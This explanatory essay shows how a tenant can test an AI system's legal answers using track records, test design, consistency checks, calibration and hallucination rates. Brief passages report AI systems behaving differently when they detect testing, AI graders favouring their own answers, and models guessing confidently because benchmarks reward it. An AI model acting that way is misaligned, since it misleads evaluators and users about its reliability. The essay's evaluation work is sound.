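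Every source starts with a weight of 1. The volunteer adds up the weights behind each answer and follows the answer with the larger total. Once the result is known, every source that was wrong loses a fixed share, η (the Greek letter eta), of its weight. This share can be at most one half. The table shows three rounds with η = ½. The weight before each round is in brackets.

| Round | System A | System B | System C | Volunteer follows | Result | New weights (A, B, C) |
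|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tenant (1) | Landlord (1) | Landlord (1) | Landlord, 2 to 1 | Tenant | 1, ½, ½ |
| 2 | Tenant (1) | Tenant (½) | Landlord (½) | Tenant, 1½ to ½ | Tenant | 1, ½, ¼ |
| 3 | Landlord (1) | Tenant (½) | Tenant (¼) | Landlord, 1 to ¾ | Landlord | 1, ¼, ⅛ |

In the third round, the volunteer follows A against the other two and is right. A simple majority vote would have been wrong in the first and third rounds.

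If one of the sources never makes a mistake, the volunteer will make at most three, however many weeks the process lasts and without knowing at the start which source is perfect. Whenever the volunteer is wrong, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong answer. That weight is then halved, so the total falls to three-quarters of its previous value or less. The total starts at 3 and can't fall below 1, the weight of the perfect source. A fourth mistake is impossible because it would bring the total down to at most 3 × (¾)⁴, or about 0.95.

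Usually no source is perfect. If there are *n* sources and the best of them makes *m* mistakes, then, as Arora and colleagues prove,

volunteer's mistakes ≤ 2(1 + η)*m* + (2 ln *n*)/η

where ln is the natural logarithm. With three sources, η = 0.1 and 50 mistakes by the best source, the limit is 132. The volunteer can improve on this by choosing a source at random each week, with a probability proportional to its weight. The limit on the average number of mistakes is then (1 + η)*m* + (ln *n*)/η, or 66. Neither limit assumes that the sources are independent or that the future resembles the past. But both compare the volunteer only with the best available source, so if all three systems are bad at housing law, the volunteer will be too.

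Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction*, offers this family of methods as a partial answer to Goldman's problem of the layperson and two experts. Instead of deciding which expert to believe, the layperson can combine their predictions according to each expert's track record. Herrmann's conditions are that the layperson faces a sequence of similar questions, sees every source's prediction before making their own, and normally learns each result. A tenant with one question about a lease doesn't meet these conditions, but an advice desk that handles many such questions might.

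The weights can also be slow to reflect an update that makes a system worse. After the three rounds above, A would have to make three more mistakes than C before their weights were equal.

Huang's *Track Records* shows another way good records can mislead. In a computer model, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads by tossing it themselves and adopting some of the opinions of colleagues with the best records. The records are public and error-free, yet on average these scientists end up less accurate than scientists who rely only on their own tosses. A few lucky scientists lead the rankings early on, and the others copy their views before the records are very informative. Accuracy improves greatly when everyone waits for 50 tosses before using the records.

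These scientists influence one another, while the three AI systems answer separately, so 50 isn't a minimum for the tenant's test. But the model is a good reason not to drop a system, or recommend it to friends, after only two or three answers.

### How a test can mislead

Old tribunal decisions are often online, so the system may have memorised them, or may look them up if it can search the web. Decisions published after the system's release make a safer test if the tenant turns web search off. If the system gets 29 of 30 old cases right but only 22 of 30 new ones, the lower score is the better guide to its reliability.

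The questions may also be too easy to guess. If tenants won 24 of the 30 cases, a system that always answers "the tenant" will score 80% without knowing any law. The tenant can choose equal numbers of cases that tenants won and lost, or score the two groups separately. It also helps to ask questions with many possible answers, as Goldman's point about luck suggests. A system that guesses at random will get three yes-or-no questions right one time in eight. If each question has 20 equally likely answers, such as which of 20 sums the tribunal awarded, the chance is one in 8,000.

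Vague answers can also distort the score. "A court might well find this clause unfair, though much depends on the circumstances" fits either result. Suppose the system gives 20 clear right answers, 4 wrong ones and 6 vague ones. A generous scorer would give it 26 out of 30, or 87%, and a strict one 20 out of 30, or 67%. The tenant can avoid the problem by asking for a one-word prediction before the explanation, and by counting "it depends" as no answer.

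Thirty questions may provide fewer than thirty pieces of evidence. If the tenant asks about ten cases in three wordings each, a system that misunderstands one case will probably get all three versions wrong, so the tenant should count cases, not wordings. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models played the same games many times. Uncertainty intervals that accounted for the repetition were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals, which treated every trial as independent. Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items.

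The tenant could have another AI system mark long answers, but Arawjo cites research showing that AI graders tend to favour longer or more confident answers, and sometimes favour their own. High agreement with human graders on a sample isn't enough to make the AI's scores safe to use. In Arawjo's simulations, several common measures of agreement were close to perfect when the risk of a false finding was highest.

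Arawjo proposes using the sample to correct the scores. Suppose an AI grader passes 90% of 200 answers, and a lawyer grades 30 of these, chosen at random. If the AI grader passed 27 of the 30 and the lawyer passed only 24, the AI grader's pass rate was 10 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected score is 80%. This score is still uncertain, because it depends partly on just 30 answers.

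### Which successes a layperson can observe

A layperson can use a test like this only if they can tell whether an answer was right, and people can easily be mistaken about that. In Levy's brake pad case, the new pads worked well, but the car may not have needed them. A driver could ask how often friends' mechanics recommend new pads, but the friends may drive differently or on different roads. Levy says that a fair comparison would require assigning a large number of drivers to mechanics at random.

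Correct predictions are the easiest successes to observe, provided that nobody's actions in the meantime affect the result. Anyone can see whether an eclipse happens on the stated day or which side a tribunal rules for. Repairs are also fairly easy to judge, and Levy agrees that a better repair record is a reason to choose one mechanic over another. But the layperson needs some idea of what would have happened without the repair. Goldman adds this condition in passing when he writes of a treated system recovering faster than untreated ones. Most colds clear up within a couple of weeks, so a patient who recovers from one after following a chatbot's advice has learnt little about whether the advice helped.

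Advice to take a precaution is much harder to score, because the person who follows it never sees what would have happened otherwise. If an AI system tells the tenant to add a clause to the next lease and no dispute follows, the clause may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Herrmann finds the same difficulty with policy makers whose decisions affect the events they try to predict, and leaves it largely to future work. Experts may also disagree about the results of advice, as they do about deaths in a recession. Levy also cites the Covid lockdowns, which probably prevented many deaths from the virus but probably also did economic and psychological harm.

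Levy's argument therefore holds for many everyday records, but a planned test can avoid part of the problem. The driver could take the mechanic a car whose brake pads another garage has just measured and found to be sound. Few people would go to this trouble with a mechanic, but a similar test is easy with an AI system. The tenant can include leases that a court or a paid lawyer has already found to be sound, and see whether the system raises false alarms.

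Suppose the system warns of a serious problem in 9 out of 10 bad leases. The tenant also needs to know how often it warns of one in sound leases. If it does so in 8 out of 10, the likelihood ratio of a warning is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so a warning is almost no evidence that a lease is bad. If it does so in only 1 out of 10, the ratio is 9.

The tenant still has to trust the court or lawyer that found the leases sound, but doesn't have to trust the system. The tenant can discover that the system raises false alarms without being able to say what is wrong with its reasons. This method doesn't work when nobody has an answer to check the system's against, as when the tenant asks whether an unusual new clause will be enforceable in ten years.

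## Whether a good record carries over to a new question

Suppose the tenant has tested the AI system on 60 past deposit disputes, and it got 57 right, or 95%. But no court has ruled on the tenant's own lease, which may differ from the tested cases in ways that make the system less reliable. Any track record, including a lawyer's, may fail to carry over to a new case, but this risk is probably greater for an AI system.

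### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

Scientists have a similar problem with computer simulations, which take more steps than anyone could check. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, the theory that people can have good reason to believe a simulation's results without following its steps, provided the simulation is reliable, meaning it gives true results most of the time.

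They adapted the theory from earlier work by Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a good espresso machine. If a good machine made today's cup, tomorrow's will probably be good as well, but a bad machine that made one good cup by luck offers no such assurance. In Goldman's theory the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek add that people should be able to give reasons for thinking so, and they describe four sources of reasons:

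1. verification and validation, which check that the program correctly carries out its mathematical model and that its results match measurements of the real world;
2. robustness analysis, which looks for results that several differently built models share;
3. the past successes and failures of the methods that went into the program;
4. expert knowledge.

Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. The two worked in different ways but agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak. One put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher than the other.

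The tenant can't use all of these. A language model contains no written model of housing law that someone could check it against, and the tenant has no expert knowledge. But validation and past success both consist of comparing answers with outcomes, which the tenant's test does.

The espresso argument depends on tomorrow's order being for the same kind of coffee. Durán and Formanek themselves warn that a method with a good history in one field can cause errors in a completely different one. They don't explain how to tell when a new case is different enough to matter.

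### The problem of range

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, asks which cases should count in measuring a system's reliability. If every case a system could receive counts, almost no AI system is reliable. He cites a test of image-recognition software that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When the researchers rotated the vehicles, the software got 97% of the possible positions wrong and mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough.

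He also discusses programs that classify faces as male or female. They were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group they handled worst, and guessing would score about 50%. If 80% of the photos in a test showed white men and the rest showed people from that group, such a program would score about 92%, well above its accuracy for the second group and somewhat below its accuracy for white men.

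Buijsman thinks that people can still learn things from such systems, so reliability must depend on a smaller range of cases. But the range can't be so small that it includes only successes. Somebody who multiplies numbers by adding them will get 2 × 2 right, and nobody would call the method reliable for that one sum. He therefore proposes choosing the range by two rules that don't depend on where the system does well:

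1. The content should be similar. If the system says that a picture shows a hammer, the relevant cases are those in which it says "hammer" and those in which "hammer" would have been correct.
2. The input should be similar, so the relevant cases are those that small and plausible changes to the picture would produce.

The first rule is easy for the tenant to apply. Suppose the system got 27 of 30 earlier test cases right. It said the clause was unenforceable in ten cases, and the court disagreed in three of them. It said the clause was enforceable in the other 20 and was always right. The system was right in 90% of all cases, but in only 70% of those where it gave the answer the tenant received.

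The narrower score is more relevant but less certain. It comes from only ten cases, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from about 40% to 89%. Buijsman accepts that the range of cases must be neither too wide nor too narrow, but gives no formula for choosing it.

The second rule is harder to apply, because a layperson may not know which changes are small. A one-word difference between two leases can give them opposite legal effects, and the same legal rule may cover leases that look nothing alike. Levy's objection therefore applies to the second rule.

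### The user and the stakes

Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that computational reliabilism leaves out the person who reads the result. They imagine a robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's weaknesses will be more careful. So the same result can lead one person to true beliefs most of the time and mislead another.

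The Oxford trial supports them, because people using chatbots named a relevant medical condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. The tenant should therefore word the test questions as a tenant would. If the tenant copies a judge's tidy summary of the facts into each question, the score won't show how well the system answers questions in a tenant's own words.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the more harm a mistake could do, the higher the share of true beliefs a process should need to count as reliable. They use a standard example from philosophy, in which a man sees a long queue at his bank on Friday and goes home, remembering that the bank opens on Saturdays. If a late deposit would cost him a small fine, most people would say he knows the bank will be open. But if it would ruin him, many would say he doesn't know until he checks the opening hours.

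Philosophers disagree over whether the stakes can affect what someone knows. The tenant doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the size of the deposit affects whether being right 95% of the time is good enough, not how often the system is right.

Since most users can't assess a system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want them to rely on certifiers, institutions that test how well a system and its users work together. The developer would have to tell the certifier about the main design choices and the problems it expects. This would help a tenant who already trusts the certifier. Schmidt and Blatt add that such trust is reasonable mainly in liberal democracies, where critics are free to expose misconduct.

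### How people expect AI ability to carry over

When people see an AI system answer one question, they form expectations about others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of expectations the human generalisation function. They measured it with an online survey:

1. A participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly.
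2. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question.
3. The participant could revise the first estimate.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs likely to produce a change. They then trained a program to predict people's reactions. It predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

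The researchers next compared these predicted expectations with the real answers of eight language models. When belief in a right answer and doubt about a wrong one counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When doubt about a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, as it might for someone who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, slightly below the best model's 0.392. GPT-4's general ability gave it no advantage when mistakes mattered most, because people expected it to succeed on questions that it got wrong.

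A more capable system can give its users more wrong answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one system that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Users soon learn to give the first system only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. They see the second do multivariable calculus and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask it equal numbers of the three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong.

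The study has limits. The participants saw only one answer before revising their estimates, and the expectations in the final comparison came from the program, not directly from people. The models are also old, and people may have learnt more about AI since the study.

### Why success at hard questions is weaker evidence for an AI system

When a person succeeds at a hard task, that is strong evidence that they can do the easier tasks leading up to it. Someone who can do multivariable calculus can almost always do single-variable calculus, because schools teach that first and the harder subject builds on it. A lawyer who wins complicated appeals about leases has almost certainly learnt how much notice a tenant must give. People also have a fair idea of what other people find difficult.

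A language model doesn't have to learn things in that order, because its abilities depend on what its training material contained and which answers its developers rewarded. That probably explains much of the difference, though nobody can yet predict a model's mistakes from its training.

The best-known evidence comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, in which Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They also asked people how hard each kind of question seemed. The models did worse on questions that people expected to be hard, so human expectations were of some use in predicting errors. But with few exceptions, the models made errors on even the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium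 or high difficulty, and no model in Meta's LLaMA family answered 60% of the easiest ones correctly.

These models are now several generations old. Zhou and colleagues later documented dozens of similar failures by newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often such failures happened.

More recent studies have compared what is difficult for people with what is difficult for AI. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 models, up to GPT-5, questions from medical, English and college-entrance exams whose difficulty for students was already known. They asked the models to guess how hard each question was for students. On a scale where 1 means two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, the guesses averaged 0.28, and GPT-5's scored 0.34. A ranking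 based on the models' own mistakes matched the questions' difficulty for students even less well.

The mismatch shows that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for an AI system. Much of it arose because the models easily answered many questions that the students found hard, so it doesn't show that the models failed at easy ones.

Other results point the same way, some more strongly than others. *RIDE* (2025) tested 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions and found that their error rates diverged from human ratings of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) examined AI systems that grade short answers and found that they did not reliably do badly on the items that human graders disagreed about. By contrast, *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty,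 though this varies widely between subjects and tests. None of these studies gives an error rate for the newest systems on questions that people find easy, and that rate may now be low.

Human experts aren't perfectly predictable either. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that experts can do worse than novices on problems that resemble those in their own field but work differently. Their habits of thought still feel trustworthy, so they don't notice that the problem is unfamiliar. This is a theory based on earlier research, with no new data. If it is right, a housing lawyer's success with flats could make both the lawyer and the client too confident about a lease on a shop.

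Margondai and colleagues cite research on a related weakness, in which AI models pass tests of a concept and then fail to apply it. The tenant's system might define an unfair term correctly but not recognise one in the lease. An AI system may also behave differently when it can tell someone is testing it.

### Working out the chance for the new question

The tenant can allow for all this with a short calculation. Suppose the system is 95% reliable on questions of the tested kind, and there is a 70% chance that the tenant's question is of that kind. If it isn't, suppose the system is only 60% reliable. Then

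chance that the answer is right = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.845

or 84.5%. The chance of a wrong answer has risen from 5% to 15.5%, about three times as high. The table shows what happens when one of the three figures changes.

| Chance that the question is of the tested kind | Reliability if it is | Reliability if it isn't | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 95% | 60% | 84.5% |
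| 90% | 95% | 60% | 91.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 100% | 60% | 88.0% |
| 70% | 85% | 60% | 77.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 80% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 95% | 30% | 75.5% |

The tenant knows most about the 95%, because it comes from the test. For 57 right answers out of 60, the Wilson interval is about 86% to 98%. If the other two figures stay the same, the result lies between about 78% and 87%. Testing the system on hundreds more cases of the same kind would narrow this range, but even a perfect score would raise the result only to 88%.

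The 60% is harder to estimate, but the tenant can get a rough idea by testing the system on questions unlike the first set, such as disputes over repairs or deposits in another country. Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, but a system that confidently applies the wrong rule could do worse. In the worst case, where the system got every question outside the tested kind wrong, the chance of a right answer would still be 0.70 × 0.95, or 66.5%.

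The 70% is the hardest figure for a layperson to estimate, because it requires judging whether the tenant's lease raises the same legal question as the tested ones. The tenant could estimate it by picking 20 disputes that seem to be like the tested ones and asking a housing lawyer which of them really are. If the lawyer agrees about 14, then 70% is a reasonable figure. This costs money and relies on the lawyer, though only for a narrow question.

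If the tenant can say only that the first figure is between 50% and 90% and the last between 30% and 80%, the result could be from 62.5% to 93.5%. That range is much wider than the one from the test score, so the tenant will usually learn more by finding out whether the question is typical than by adding questions of the same kind to the test.

### Signs that a question is outside the tested range

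A layperson can look for several signs that a question differs from the tested ones. The first is a change since the test cases arose. Buijsman describes programs that predicted demand for products well until the Covid pandemic, when people bought far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud-detection programs had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but this signal stopped being useful once many honest customers were making such purchases. The tenant can note the date of the newest decision in the test and check a government website for later changes to the law on deposits.

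Rules also differ from place to place, so a high score on English cases is weak evidence about a flat in Scotland, which has its own housing law. The tenant can see that the tested cases came from somewhere else without knowing how the laws differ. Buijsman cites a similar problem with image-recognition software, which did worse on objects from outside Western countries and could recognise soap in a bottle but not a bar of soap.

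Missing facts are harder to notice, but a few published decisions can help, because they usually state the facts that the court considered important. If judges keep mentioning when the lease began or whether the landlord registered the deposit, and the tenant left these details out, the tenant's question was not like the tested ones. The tenant can then add the details and ask again.

Finally, a good record may not carry over to a rare question. Zhou and colleagues' models were less accurate about little-known cities than about famous ones. Margondai and colleagues cite a mathematical argument that even a language model with well-calibrated probabilities must sometimes invent answers about rarely mentioned facts. The tenant can search published decisions for the wording of the clause. If dozens contain it, the question is probably common, but if none do, the system may have had little to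 learn from.

Any of these four signs is a reason to lower the 70%. Finding none of them is only weak reassurance, because two leases can differ in a way that only a lawyer would notice. When a sign appears, the tenant can often run a new test on cases that share the feature, such as recent decisions or decisions from the right country.

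## Consistency and stated confidence of a single system

The tenant can get evidence about their own question by asking the system about the lease again, whereas a track record comes from other questions. If the system says once that a court would enforce the clause and once that it wouldn't, the tenant can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing any law.

### Asking the same question again

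A language model chooses each piece of its answer partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Someone who saw only one of these dates would have had no reason to suspect a guess, but seeing all three would have shown them that at least two were wrong.

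As in the test on past cases, the tenant should start a new conversation each time, with any memory feature turned off. Asking more than two or three times also helps. If a system gives a different answer 10% of the time, three attempts will miss it 73% of the time (0.9³), and ten will miss it 35% of the time.

### Measuring the spread of answers

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this check into a measurement. They wanted to catch what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right protein variant on one attempt and a similar but wrong one on the next. Their method has three steps:

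1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten answers for most of their tests.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

The simplest version needs only the answers themselves. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then

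semantic entropy = −(sum of *p* ln *p* over all groups)

Suppose the tenant asks ten times and gets seven answers that a court would not enforce the clause and three that it would. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3), or about 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed, 0.69 if they split five to five, and 2.30 if all ten meant different things. *HalluScan* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum of 2.30 to get a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.27. For a yes-or-no question the tenant can just count the answers, but the formula is useful when answers fall into many groups.

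A seven-to-three split shows only roughly how often the system gives each answer, because ten answers are a small sample. It doesn't mean that the majority answer has a 70% chance of being right.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on questions about trivia, life sciences and other subjects, using several models from three families. Given a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for a version of the method that ignored meaning, and chance would give 50%. The method also worked on 150 claims from short biographies written by GPT-4.

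The models in that study are several generations old, but researchers still use the method. Every check requires many answers, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) tries to reduce the computation this takes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) applies the method to single claims by drawing 25 answers and sorting them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The tenant can do something similar by counting how many of ten new answers name the same statute.

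In one case, the grouping software wrongly treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look uncertain when it wasn't. A layperson may make the opposite mistake and treat different answers as the same, since "void" and "unenforceable" seem similar but can mean different things in law. The tenant can avoid some of these errors by asking for a yes or no first.

### Rewordings and logical checks

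Rewording a question can reveal inconsistencies that repeating it doesn't. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked GPT-4 for the probabilities of future events, with several wordings for each event. For 12.5% of the events, its highest and lowest answers differed by more than 20 percentage points. They also repeated a single wording and found that random variation explained less than a fifth of these gaps.

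They also tested a small model trained to decide whether a case involved a human-rights violation. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its decision. But when they reworded the fact that carried the most weight in the model's calculation, half of its "no violation" decisions flipped. The tenant can't see which fact carries the most weight, but can reword each one in turn.

A logical check asks different questions whose right answers must fit together. The probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must sum to one:

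P(A) + P(not A) = 1

Suppose the system gives a 30% chance that a court would enforce the clause and, in a new conversation, a 50% chance that it would not. The second answer implies a 50% chance of enforcement, 20 points above the first. Whatever the right probability is, at least one answer must be off by 10 points or more.

A narrower claim also can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. For example, Argentina can't be more likely to win the World Cup than to get through the group stage, and the tenant can't be more likely to recover the whole deposit than at least half of it.

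GPT-4 strongly violated the first rule on 10.9% of Fluri and colleagues' questions, compared with 52.6% for GPT-3.5. It failed a harder check involving conditional probabilities 58.8% of the time. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse.

### How well inconsistency predicts error

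In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether inconsistent forecasters are also inaccurate. They built forecasters from eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and gave them questions whose outcomes the researchers already knew but which were decided after the models' training. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, if a forecaster gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

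They then compared these scores with the forecasters' Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that the more inconsistent forecasters were also less accurate, and one near 0 means that inconsistency was a poor predictor of accuracy.

| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A happens) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation sum to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
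| A narrower claim is no likelier than a broader one | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check in the first row did best. To use it, the tenant could ask for the chance that the landlord goes to court, the chance that the landlord wins if that happens, and the chance that the landlord goes to court and wins. The negation check is easier but less dependable. On the news questions, forecasters that did worse on it were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

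These correlations compare whole systems, so they don't show how well an inconsistency identifies a particular wrong answer. The study also covered few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several checks, including the negation check, by always answering 50%. When they adjusted one model's forecasts to make them more consistent, its accuracy didn't reliably improve.

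They also cite a 2023 study by Raj and colleagues, which found little or no correlation between how accurate a model was and how consistently it answered reworded questions. The study tested models on common misconceptions, which a model can repeat however someone words the question.

### Why agreement proves less than contradiction

When a source contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which one, and the source may still be useful. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, by rotating or mirroring positions that had no pawns. Those changes can't affect who is winning, yet in about 6% of 200,000 positions, the program's evaluations of the original and changed versions differed by more than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. Large differences were much rarer, but some revealed mistakes that a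 beginner could recognise.

Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove that it is correct, because a system can make the same mistake every time. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't catch such errors, which a model can learn from mistakes in its training data. If most web pages about deposits describe the law before a recent change, the system may give the old rule ten times out of ten. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* also warns that a model can produce an invalid explanation with high statistical confidence.

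The value of agreement therefore depends on how many of a system's errors are stable. Suppose all ten answers match on 90% of the questions where the system's usual answer is right. When its usual answer is wrong, all ten match every time if the error is stable and 10% of the time if it isn't. This gives the following likelihood ratios.

| Share of errors that are stable | Ratio if all ten answers match | Ratio if they don't |
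|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.11 |
| Half | 1.6 | 0.22 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 1.1 |

If a system's usual answer has an 80% chance of being right and half of the system's errors are stable, ten matching answers raise that chance only to 87%, while a split among them lowers it to 47%. If 90% of the errors are stable, neither result changes the chance much.

The tenant could estimate these figures by asking the system about each past case ten times. But if the system gets 57 of 60 cases right, its three errors are too few to show what share are stable. A second system may not make the same stable error, though it can.

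### Stated confidence

The tenant can also ask the system to state its confidence in each answer. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose the tenant asks for a confidence percentage with each of 100 test answers and gets these results.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% |
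| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |

The system is well calibrated at 60% but overconfident above that. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 percentage points. When the system next states 95%, the tenant should treat the answer as about 85% likely to be right, or odds of 5.7 to 1 instead of 19 to 1. The 85% is approximate because that row has only 40 answers.

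Stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the tenant tell the system's better answers from its worse ones. The same system got 73 of the 100 answers right, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it stated 73% confidence in every answer.

A model also has an internal measure of confidence, the probability it assigns to its answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that large models' probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But chatbots don't usually show these probabilities, so most people have to judge a model's confidence from the wording of its answer.

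*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that language models internally assign to their answers with people's estimates of whether those answers are right. In the experiments, 301 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or a version of GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, but people's estimates were higher for it only 59% to 60% of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were.

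Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People judged more accurately how likely an answer was to be right when the doubt stated in the explanation matched the model's internal confidence, for example when it opened with "I am not sure" and the model had given its answer a low probability. They still didn't answer the multiple-choice questions any better themselves, because knowing that an answer is doubtful didn't tell them which one was right.

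The models are old, and newer systems may express doubt differently. Steyvers and colleagues also cite evidence that the percentage a model gives when asked for its confidence is less accurate than its internal probability. The tenant should therefore check the system's stated percentages against past cases before relying on them.

### How often systems answer when they should decline

The clearest way for a system to express doubt is to decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the test behind Artificial Analysis's hallucination rates. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields including law, health and software. The systems have no web search, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The rate is

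hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

When the test appeared in November 2025, GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% and Grok 4 had 64%. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) quotes Artificial Analysis's rates as of June 2026: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 28% for GLM-5.2. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a far lower rate for Google's new model on a revised version of the test. That would be a large improvement, but the figure comes from a news article, not Artificial Analysis's own results page.

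The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a system did not get right, but it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are wrong. In Jackson and colleagues' results, GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and had a rate of 26%. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would therefore give about 49 wrong answers (81% of 61) and Haiku about 22 (26% of 84). Leaving aside partly right answers, GPT-5 was right on 44% of the questions it answered and Haiku on 42%. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers overall, but the answers it did give were no more reliable than GPT-5's.

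A system that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless. One results page from Artificial Analysis shows the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B, probably because it seldom answers. Jackson and colleagues therefore also publish an index that adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. The index runs from −100 to 100, and at launch only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

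These questions are deliberately hard, so systems should do better on ordinary ones. Web search also reduces errors. In another test, which covered law, medicine, research and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 gave false information in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

### Why systems guess

Kalai and colleagues trace wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from a large body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays at this stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but they argue that developers have little incentive to do this because most benchmarks score a refusal the same as a wrong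 answer.

On such a test, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Suppose instead that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *k* points. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

A guess with probability *p* of being right has an expected score above zero only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, guessing always raises the expected score. With a penalty of one point, as in the AA-Omniscience index, it does so only when *p* is above 50%, and with a penalty of three points, only when *p* is above 75%.

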